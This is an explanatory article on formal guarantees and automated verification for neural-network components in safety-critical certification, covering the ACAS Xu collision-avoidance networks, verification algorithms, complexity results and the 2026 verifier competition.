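# Formal guarantees for machine-learning components and how to rank them for high-assurance certification

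## What a formal guarantee says and what high assurance means

A machine-learning component is a trained model, together with the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs, used as part of a larger system. Developers usually judge such a component by running it on examples that were not in its training data and counting the errors. A formal guarantee is a statement about the component's behaviour, proved from stated assumptions. Such guarantees matter most where a failure could kill people and a regulator must certify the system before it is used, as with aircraft.

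### A collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes measurements of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware, and then explored replacing the table with neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) analysed an early prototype with 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network receives five numbers (the distance to the intruder, two angles for its position and heading, and the two speeds) and returns a score for each advisory, and the system issues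 the advisory with the lowest score.

A neural network of this kind is a chain of simple calculations. Its units stand in layers. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds another number called a bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). For a whole layer the calculation is

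Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ),

where Vᵢ₋₁ holds the values of the previous layer, Wᵢ the weights and Bᵢ the biases. Training sets the weights and biases from examples, and in a static network they stay fixed afterwards. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers, the layers between input and output.

A ReLU unit is active when it passes its sum on and inactive when it returns zero. Once the state of every unit is known, the network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 10⁹⁰. Verification research still faces this constraint. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the 2017 method to convolutional networks, the type common in image processing, and encodes each ReLU the same way.

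Suppose engineers simulate 10,000 encounters in which an intruder approaches head-on at close range, and the network never answers "clear of conflict". If the encounters are an independent random sample of those the aircraft will meet, the engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate in such encounters is below about 3 in 10,000. They cannot conclude that no failure exists. A grid with only 100 values for each of the five inputs has ten billion points, and the network could still give a wrong advisory between two of them. Earlier certification work on the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues consider this number insufficient to prove that the continuous networks have no faulty behaviour.

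They instead proved that "clear of conflict" never gets the lowest score in a whole region. The region covers every situation in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft, with both aircraft above set speeds of nearly 1,000 feet per second. The proof succeeded for all 42 networks to which the property applies. The other three networks serve encounters in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remain before vertical separation is lost.

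### The five parts of a guarantee

The head-on result, like any formal guarantee, has five parts: a property, a set of inputs, an object, a strength and a list of assumptions.

The *property* is the condition that the outputs must meet. Together with the condition on the inputs, it forms the specification, which people can get wrong. Katz and colleagues also tested the property that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when that was a turn, so the fault was in the property. A proof can also succeed on a property that falls short of what passengers or bystanders care about. None of the ten main properties in the study amounts to "the aircraft do not collide", which depends on how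 both aircraft move after the advisory.

The *inputs covered* may be a small neighbourhood or a large region. Katz and colleagues call a network locally robust at a single input x if it picks the same advisory for every input x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, meaning that no single input value differs by more than δ. They tested five arbitrary points on one network. Three were robust at δ = 0.1, the largest distance tested, and the limit for the other two lay between 0.025 and 0.05. These results do not show whether the network is robust at other points. A global property covers the whole input domain. Their version of global robustness requires any two inputs within δ of each other to produce scores within some ε of each other. They checked this by encoding two copies of the network side by side, but managed it only for small networks. The head-on property falls between local and global properties.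 It covers a region that an engineer can describe in flight terms, but only a fraction of the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the component is meant to work.

The input set also determines how far a guarantee covers deliberate attacks. An attacker searches for a network's weak points, while random faults, such as sensor noise or a broken part, occur regardless of them. The attacker is looking for an adversarial input, which is a correctly handled input changed slightly so that the network fails. If a network fails on one input in a billion, random inputs will seldom trigger the failure, but an attacker who can find and present that input will trigger it every time. A deterministic guarantee holds for every input in a stated set, so it covers both accidents and attacks as long as the input stays in the set. A bound on a failure rate depends on how often each input occurs,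 which attackers can change. Aviation's usual safety calculations also leave out attacks. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), excludes sabotage from its definition of the external events that contribute to failures.

The *object* of a guarantee is the thing it holds for. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes the model, a mathematical formula, from the component, the hardware or software that implements one or more models along with their pre- and post-processing. Converting a model to run on an aircraft computer can alter it slightly, for instance when engineers store the weights with fewer digits or remove some of them, and this can change its performance (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023, *Formal and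 Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*). A proof about the trained model therefore needs a further argument before it applies to the deployed code.

The *strength* is either certainty or a probability. A probabilistic guarantee often contains two numbers, as in "the component's failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence". The confidence is how often the method of drawing and counting samples gives a correct bound. An estimate alone is not a formal guarantee. For example, Durand and colleagues used an efficient sampling method on a network that finds runways in camera images and estimated its failure probability at 5.8 × 10⁻³, after stopping the method early for illustration. This estimate is useful to an engineer, but it has no error bound or confidence level.

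The *assumptions* are what the proof takes as given. For the head-on property, they include the accuracy of the sensor readings and the correctness of the program that produced the proof. For a bound from tests, the main assumption is that the test encounters resemble those in service. Assumptions are the easiest part to leave out of a summary, but a guarantee gives no protection if its assumptions fail.

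### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a specification of a network or find a counterexample, which is an input in the set that violates the property. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) treats soundness as a requirement for every formal method. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. An incomplete verifier can still be sound, but it may fail to prove a true property, and someone must then examine the false alarm by other means.

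Katz and colleagues proved that their procedure is sound and complete, but both terms need qualifying in practice. The program ran out of time checking that a network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large, across every angle and all distances up to 60,760 feet. Completeness doesn't limit how long the procedure can take, and the underlying problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. On another property, the program found a counterexample, an input on which the network departed from the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

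The soundness proof applies to exact arithmetic, but the program used floating-point numbers, which are rounded, because exact fractions would have been far slower. The team measured the accumulated rounding error at intervals and restored the calculation when the error passed 10⁻⁶. They say this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness. Urban and Miné write that many tools are sound only for an idealised version of the program, and that their makers should state this limit openly.

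### Assurance levels and the 10⁻⁹ target

A standard assigns each item an assurance level based on the severity of its failure, and that level determines how rigorous the evidence must be. In civil aviation the levels run from A to D, with a level E for items that have no effect on safety. The table combines these levels with the FAA's severity classes and the failure probabilities it allows.

| Level | Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
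|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | About 10⁻³ or less |

Automotive safety integrity levels run from A to D, and safety integrity levels for general industry run from 1 to 4. The strictest level comes last on both scales, so level D for cars roughly corresponds to level A for aircraft. High assurance means the strict end of any of these scales, where a failure could kill people.

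The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from a rough calculation, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. In the 1960s the British aviation authority, working on Concorde, put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a target of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. Checking the total across every hazard proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹.

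The FAA has never relied on the 10⁻⁹ threshold alone. It applies the threshold to hazards that engineers can control statistically, such as parts wearing out, and also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A calculation that meets the threshold is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

The 10⁻⁹ figure is even harder to apply to software, which fails because of design mistakes, not wear. *Introduction to DO-178C*, a guide by Rapita Systems, which sells avionics testing tools, notes that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. Aviation instead prescribes activities for finding and removing them. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) explains that DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, assigns its levels by the worst effect that anomalous software behaviour could have on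 the aircraft, and attaches a list of objectives to each level. Rapita Systems counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B and 62 at level C. The levels differ more in how many objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the developer does the checking: 33 at level A, 21 at level B and 8 at level C. A level A certificate for a program therefore does not mean that anyone has measured its failure rate at 10⁻⁹.

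A wrong output from a static neural network is more like a design error than a worn part, since the same input will produce the same error again. This makes it hard to say how much evidence is enough. Agogino and colleagues list many kinds of evidence for machine-learning components but leave open how much each level of criticality requires. The answer also depends on the surrounding system. In the illustrative landing system of Durand and colleagues, a wrong pitch angle is catastrophic and calls for level A, while a failure to detect the runway is only major. The runway detector gets level C and a target of 10⁻⁴ per approach because satellite navigation, instrument landing equipment and a separate health monitor all check it.

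### Readiness is a different scale

"High maturity" can mean strict assurance or a high position on the technology readiness level (TRL) scale. This scale has nine levels, and the US Government Accountability Office describes it in *Technology Readiness Levels* as a common way to express a technology's maturity. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a technology is at level 1 when researchers have reported its basic principles, level 4 when a component works in the laboratory, level 7 when a prototype works in its operational environment, and level 9 when the finished system has succeeded in actual missions.

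Readiness measures what people have demonstrated so far, while an assurance level reflects how much harm a failure could do and therefore how much evidence an applicant must provide. One can be high while the other is low. A passenger entertainment system may have flown for years, which puts it at readiness level 9, yet the FAA classes its failure as having no safety effect. The ACAS Xu proofs, by contrast, addressed a function whose failure could cause a collision, but they came from what Katz and colleagues call a proof-of-concept implementation. A method for producing guarantees has its own readiness level, separate from that of the component engineers apply it to.

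### Four families of mechanism

Formal guarantees for machine-learning components come from four kinds of method. Proofs over input regions use a verifier to establish a property for every input in a set, as in the head-on encounters. Bounds from sampled tests use the number of failures in random trials to put an upper limit on the failure rate, at a stated confidence. Coverage and generalisation bounds use existing data to limit how often a model will err on new data from the same source. Certificates from added noise or a restricted design require developers to change the component itself, so that robustness follows from its construction. Developers either average the component's answers over many randomly disturbed copies of an input or build it so that a small change in the input cannot change the output much.

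## How a proof covers every input in a region

The head-on property of ACAS Xu covers infinitely many possible inputs, so no program can run the network on each of them. A verifier calculates with whole sets of values instead. The methods differ in how closely these sets follow the network's real behaviour and in how much computing they need. A network with two hidden units is large enough to show the differences:

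a₁ = x₁ + x₂,  a₂ = x₁ − x₂

h₁ = ReLU(a₁),  h₂ = ReLU(a₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, so the input region is a square. The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5. It is true because y never exceeds 2, which it equals everywhere on the edge x₁ = 1. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) uses a deeper network with the same first layer and input square to illustrate its survey of verification methods.

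### Interval bounds

The cheapest method carries a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network. Both a₁ and a₂ lie between −2 and 2. After ReLU, h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, so their sum y lies between 0 and 4. For a general layer a = Wh + b, where each hⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, the upper limit of aᵢ is

Σⱼ [max(Wᵢⱼ, 0) uⱼ + min(Wᵢⱼ, 0) lⱼ] + bᵢ,

and swapping lⱼ and uⱼ gives the lower limit. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

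The bound y ≤ 4 is correct but too weak to prove y ≤ 2.5. For y to equal 4, h₁ and h₂ would both have to equal 2. But h₁ reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1), and h₂ only at (1, −1). Interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately, which loses the information that both depend on the same inputs. In a deep network, more of this information is lost at each layer.

A bound of 4 is no evidence of a violation either, since it doesn't identify an input where y exceeds 2.5. The method is therefore sound but incomplete. It is a simple case of abstract interpretation, a general theory of approximating what programs do. Urban and Miné describe tools based on this theory that already check conventional avionics code, including one that handles programs of a few million lines. The tools replace the set of possible behaviours with a larger, simpler set, and anything true of every behaviour in the larger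 set is also true of the program. Intervals are the simplest such sets for neural networks. Zonotopes and polytopes are more precise but need more computation, because they record how values depend on shared variables.

### Linear relaxation

A verifier can keep track of those dependencies by bounding each value with a linear formula in the inputs. The obstacle is ReLU, which has a kink at zero. Suppose a unit's sum a lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always active and h = a. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and h = 0. Both formulas are exact, and the unit is stable. Only an unstable unit, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation:

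αa ≤ h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l),  for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and lies on or above the graph between them. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α and lies on or below the graph. Together, the upper line and the steepest and flattest lower lines (α = 1 and α = 0) enclose a triangle that contains the graph.

In the worked network both units have l = −2 and u = 2, so h ≤ a/2 + 1. Adding the two units gives

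y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The bound drops from 4 to 3 because the terms in x₂ cancel. It is still above 2.5 because the relaxation allows the units to exceed their true values. At the input (1, 0), for example, it allows each unit to be 1.5, although each equals 1.

CROWN and its successors apply this idea to whole networks. They start from the output and substitute the linear bounds layer by layer until only the inputs remain. An upper bound on the output uses a unit's upper line where the unit enters with a positive weight and its lower line where the weight is negative. The result is one linear function that lies above the network everywhere in the region and another that lies below it. A linear function is easy to maximize over a box because each input can be set to one end of its range.

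The lower bound depends on α. In the worked network, setting α = 1 in both units gives y ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2, while setting α = 0 in both gives the exact bound, y ≥ 0. Every value between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a program can search for a good α and stop at any time. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for α by gradient ascent, according to its developers' description in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

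Tighter bounds early in a network also make later layers easier to analyse. In the second layer of Kwiatkowska and Zhang's network, one unit receives h₁ + 3h₂. Intervals put this sum between 0 and 8, and linear bounds lower the upper limit to 7. Since the sum is never negative, the unit is stable and needs no relaxation.

Linear bounds also work for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which the exact methods below cannot encode directly. Like intervals, they are sound but incomplete, and they neither prove nor disprove y ≤ 2.5.

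### Exact encodings

The approximation error disappears if the verifier treats each unstable unit as a choice between two linear cases. The worked network has four combinations:

| First unit | Second unit | Formula for y | Largest value in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

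Each row is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear formula under linear constraints. Fast algorithms for such problems have existed for decades. The four maxima prove y ≤ 2 and therefore y ≤ 2.5. Urban and Miné recall that no automatic tool can decide correctness for every conventional program. This limit does not apply to ReLU networks, because they have no loops and only finitely many cases, but the number of cases becomes a problem in larger networks.

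Exact methods try to settle the question without visiting every case. One approach uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for values satisfying both logical and arithmetic conditions. The user gives it the network, the input region and the condition that counts as a violation, in this example y ≥ 2.5. If the solver finds values that meet these conditions, they are a counterexample, or a borderline case if y is exactly 2.5. If it proves that none exist, the property holds.

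Reluplex, a solver by Katz and colleagues, builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It represents each ReLU by two variables, its values before and after activation. During the search, these values may temporarily fail to satisfy the ReLU function. Reluplex first repairs any variable that lies outside its limits, then repairs ReLU pairs that don't satisfy the function, which can push other variables outside their limits again. To limit splitting to the ReLUs that keep needing repair, it splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after it has repaired the same pair five times.

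The solver also tightens limits as it goes, which can avoid splits. In the worked example, suppose the property is violated, so that y ≥ 2.5. Since h₂ is at most 2, h₁ must be at least 0.5, so the first unit is active. By the same argument, the second unit is active too. Then y = 2x₁ ≤ 2, which is a contradiction, so the property is proved without any splits. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the units, tighter limits determined whether each of the others was active. The head-on property took 52,080 splits across 42 networks, or about 1,240 per network, compared with 2³⁰⁰ combinations in each.

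Mixed-integer programming is the other common exact encoding. It adds to each unstable unit a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ a,  h ≤ uδ,  h ≤ a − l(1 − δ).

These constraints force h = a when δ = 1 and h = 0 when δ = 0. An off-the-shelf solver can maximise y or look for a violation. It usually begins by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. Eliminating δ from the last two constraints gives h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l), the upper line of the linear relaxation. The solver therefore starts from the bound y ≤ 3 and improves it by fixing δ in one unit after another.

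This starting point depends heavily on the limits l and u. If an engineer used −1,000 and 1,000 for both units instead of calculating the limits, the constraints would still be correct, but the first bound would be y ≤ 1,001. Kwiatkowska and Zhang explain that the verifier MIPVerify first calculates coarse limits with intervals, then solves linear programs for tighter ones only where they could help.

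Loose bounds also affect how to interpret an early comparison of solvers. Katz and colleagues gave several solvers eight simple problems on ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour time limit. Reluplex solved all eight, the mixed-integer solver Gurobi solved three, two general SMT solvers solved two each, and two others solved none. But the Gurobi encoding used a very large constant instead of calculated bounds, so the test probably understates what mixed-integer programming can do. All eight problems also had solutions, so the solvers only had to find an input, not prove that none exists.

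### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines linear relaxation, which is fast but can be inconclusive, with exact case analysis, which gives a definite answer but can take far too long. The verifier quickly computes a bound for the whole region and stops if that bound proves the property. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, bounds each part and continues only with the parts it has not yet proved. It also stops if it finds a real counterexample.

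On the worked network the first bound is 3, so the verifier splits on the first unit. In the inactive half, h₁ = 0 and the relaxation gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, so that half needs no further split. In the active half, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits on the second unit. This gives y = 2x₁ in one part and y = x₁ + x₂ in the other, both at most 2. The proof needs three final cases, while full enumeration needs four. With hundreds of units, cutting off branches early can determine whether a proof finishes.

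A verifier can also split the input region. If it cuts the square into four strips, each 0.5 wide in x₂, plain intervals are enough to prove the property. In a strip where x₂ runs from p to q, h₁ is at most 1 + q and h₂ is at most 1 − p, so y ≤ 2 + (q − p) = 2.5. Splitting works well for networks with a handful of inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks. An image has thousands of inputs, and cutting each input's range in half would produce more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ boxes.

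Input splitting with intervals is not complete, however. Suppose the property were y ≤ 2, which is also true. Strips of width w prove only y ≤ 2 + w, and no finite number of cuts reduces that bound to 2. Splitting on ReLU units always ends, because once every unit has been split, each remaining case is a linear program. The table assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding weakens these results.

| Method | Result on the worked network | Sound | Complete for ReLU networks |
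|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | y ≤ 4 | Yes | No |
| Linear relaxation | y ≤ 3 | Yes | No |
| Reluplex | Rules out y ≥ 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed-integer programming | y ≤ 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Branch and bound, splitting units | y ≤ 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Interval bounds, splitting inputs | y ≤ 2.5 with four strips | Yes | No |

Most exact verifiers fit this scheme, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe Reluplex as a form of branch and bound. Verifiers differ in which part they split and how they calculate bounds. A common rule is to choose the split with the largest estimated improvement in the bound. A poor choice never makes the proof wrong, but it can make the search much longer.

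The winner of the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN, combines several of these techniques. As Ladner and colleagues report, it calculates linear bounds on graphics processors, which handle many cases in parallel, and splits where the bounds are too weak. The β in its name is a multiplier that brings the split's constraint into the bound. In the half where a₁ ≥ 0, adding βa₁ to an upper bound keeps it valid for any β ≥ 0, and a well-chosen β can make it tighter. The tool also adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that hold for every real input but exclude some of the false solutions that the relaxation allows. In the worked network, the cutting plane h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 would prove y ≤ 2 without a split. For smaller networks, the tool can pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

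If the limit on y were 1.5, the property would be false, and a verifier could return the input (1, 0), where y = 2. One counterexample does not show how large the failing region is. Backward methods start from a set of outputs and calculate its preimage, the set of inputs that lead to those outputs. In the worked network, y exceeds 1.5 on about 14% of the square. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe approximate preimage methods that can prove statements such as "at least 85% of this region satisfies the property". The percentage is a share of the region's volume, and it gives a failure probability only if every input in the region is equally likely, which is seldom true of a system in service.

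### Training a network to be easy to verify

Verifiers usually receive a finished network. In certified training, developers instead train the network so that cheap bounds are tight enough to prove the property. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. For a classifier, certified training also puts a small region around each training example and calculates bounds on the score of every class. It then forms the worst scores that the bounds allow, with the correct class at its lower limit and all other classes at their upper limits. The training program reduces a mixture of two losses:

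(1 − κ) × loss on the ordinary scores + κ × loss on the worst scores,

where κ lies between 0 and 1. Interval limits are simple functions of the weights, so the usual training algorithms can reduce this mixture too. Developers typically begin with tiny regions and enlarge them gradually, because the bounds of an untrained network over a large region are too loose to guide the training.

The extra term favours weights that keep units stable and bounds tight, so a verifier has fewer cases to split. It also rules out some functions that would fit the data better. For example, the network y′ = 2 ReLU(x₁) is simpler than the worked network and easier to verify, because intervals alone give the exact bound y′ ≤ 2. The two networks agree on half of the square, but at (0, 1) the worked network returns 1 and the simpler one returns 0, which is wrong if 1 is the correct answer.

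For this reason, certified training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the drop tends to be greater for larger regions. A larger κ gives more weight to provability. A verifier still has to check the finished network, because the training itself is not a proof and tight bounds around the training examples do not guarantee tight bounds around new inputs.

### How hard verification is

Better algorithms have made many proofs practical, but a theorem describes how hard the problem is in general. Sälzer and Lange (2022) state the problem precisely in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. They start with a network that has rational weights and piecewise linear activations, such as ReLU, and two lists of linear inequalities with rational coefficients, one for the network's inputs and one for its outputs. The problem is to decide whether some real-valued input satisfies the first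 list while the network's output satisfies the second. If the second list describes a violation, such an input is a counterexample.

The problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is both in NP and NP-hard. It is in NP if every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). It is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP.

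The usual proof of hardness starts from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. A network can imitate such a formula if 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The clause "p or not q or r" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r),

which equals 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up all n clauses, and the output condition requires a total of n. An input that meets the condition is a solution to the formula, provided that the inputs are exactly 0 or 1.

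Katz and colleagues published a proof along these lines in 2017. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in both halves, but both can be repaired and the theorem still holds. The hardness half had to keep real-valued inputs close to 0 or 1. It calculated ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and required a result between 0 and ε, but an input of 0.5 gives 0 and passes the test. Requiring a result of exactly ε instead leaves only 0 and 1. In the other half, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a counterexample and running the network on it, but they didn't show that such an input can always be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active and solve the linear program that remains.

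They also show that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. If the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because the number of cases is then limited too. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a network with only one input is hard to analyse if its depth can grow.

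NP-completeness rules out a polynomial-time method only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. It also concerns the worst case over all networks and specifications, so it doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. A certification authority can check a counterexample by running the network once. The favourable result, a proof that no counterexample exists, is harder to check because the proof may have to cover a huge number of cases.

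Researchers also made the stronger claim that exponential time is unavoidable, relying on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This is the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜᵛ steps on formulas with v variables. Froese and colleagues used the hypothesis to assess the simplest exact method, which lists every region where the network is linear. With d inputs, L layers including the output layer and at most n units in each hidden layer, the method takes time that grows roughly like n⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ᵈ. Their September 2026 revision still described the method as essentially optimal under the hypothesis.

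A month later, Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis with a method whose running time grows more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ for every c > 0. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input, and the result has a formal version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. OpenAI announced its own refutation the same week. The refutation removes the support for lower bounds that depended on the hypothesis, but it does not make them false, as Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). It also does not by itself overturn Froese and colleagues' hardness results that rest on other assumptions.

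The new algorithms don't lead to a faster verifier either. Fortnow explains that they give nothing new for NP problems whose translation into 3-SAT adds too many variables, such as the travelling salesman problem. Network verification probably has the same problem, since the formula would have to encode arithmetic on all the weights. Even for 3-SAT, the gain is purely theoretical at present. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the method will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique practical SAT solvers use. Those solvers split into cases and learn from contradictions, and Reluplex borrows from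 them. For example, if Reluplex finds a contradiction after eight nested splits and traces the cause to the fifth, it undoes the last three at once.

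## What automated verifiers can prove today

A network with two hidden units is enough to show how verifiers work, but too small to show the limits of what they can prove. The best evidence of those limits comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), in which research teams run their tools on a shared set of problems every year. Ladner and colleagues published the 2026 results.

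### The 2026 competition

The competition removes most of the differences that make verifiers hard to compare. All tools read networks and specifications in the same file formats, and the organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The regular track had 3,373 instances, grouped into 24 benchmarks.

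A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for giving up or running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark to give the best tool 100 points, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must provide a counterexample. In earlier years, the counterexample could lie slightly outside the stated input region, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct. Since 2026, it must lie within the region with no tolerance, and the organisers run the network on it to check the output. If the output misses the violation condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but the result doesn't count against another tool that reported a proof.

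| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved | Properties proved | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
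| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances. It also won the year before, when only seven tools competed, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Scores from the two years are not comparable, because the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24.

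Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the surprise second-place finisher, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and call it "vibe-coded". It combines techniques from other verifiers, such as linear bounds, zonotopes and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its makers describe as "maybe new". It solved only 56 fewer instances than the winner and gave no wrong answers. An older tool from the same university, nnenum, came eleventh. Bak is one of the competition's organisers, though scripts calculate the scores and anyone can download them. A strong verifier evidently now takes much less work to write, but an applicant for a certificate would still need a reason to believe its proofs, and competition results give only part of that reason.

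### Wrong answers and unsupported proofs

The last column of the table includes both false proofs and reported violations without a valid counterexample, which the published counts do not separate. In certification, a false proof is more serious because it could put a dangerous component into service, while an invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time. Agate has by far the most wrong answers, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. Errors also cluster, with 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers coming from a single benchmark.

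A zero in the column does not rule out false proofs, because unless the organisers know the answer beforehand, they can detect a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks address this. The first encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, as networks, so every answer is known. The second, SoundnessBench, includes properties with planted counterexamples that the usual search methods tend to miss. α,β-CROWN made its only error on SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed.

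SobolBox exposes a different weakness in the scoring. It samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs near the promising ones, and reports a property as proved if the range it has found contains no violation. That range may be too narrow, so the tool's maker calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition nevertheless credited SobolBox with 204 proved properties and recorded only two wrong answers. The tool also solved every instance of two benchmarks. For larger networks, NNV and n2v can also fall back on a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Certification therefore needs to consider how a tool reached its answers, which cannot be inferred from the number it got right.

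### Certified accuracy on images

The standard measure for image classifiers is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness at a stated distance. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University measured it for six networks made with certified training, which he describes as state of the art, and turned the results into a benchmark for the 2026 competition. He allowed α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images for each network. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

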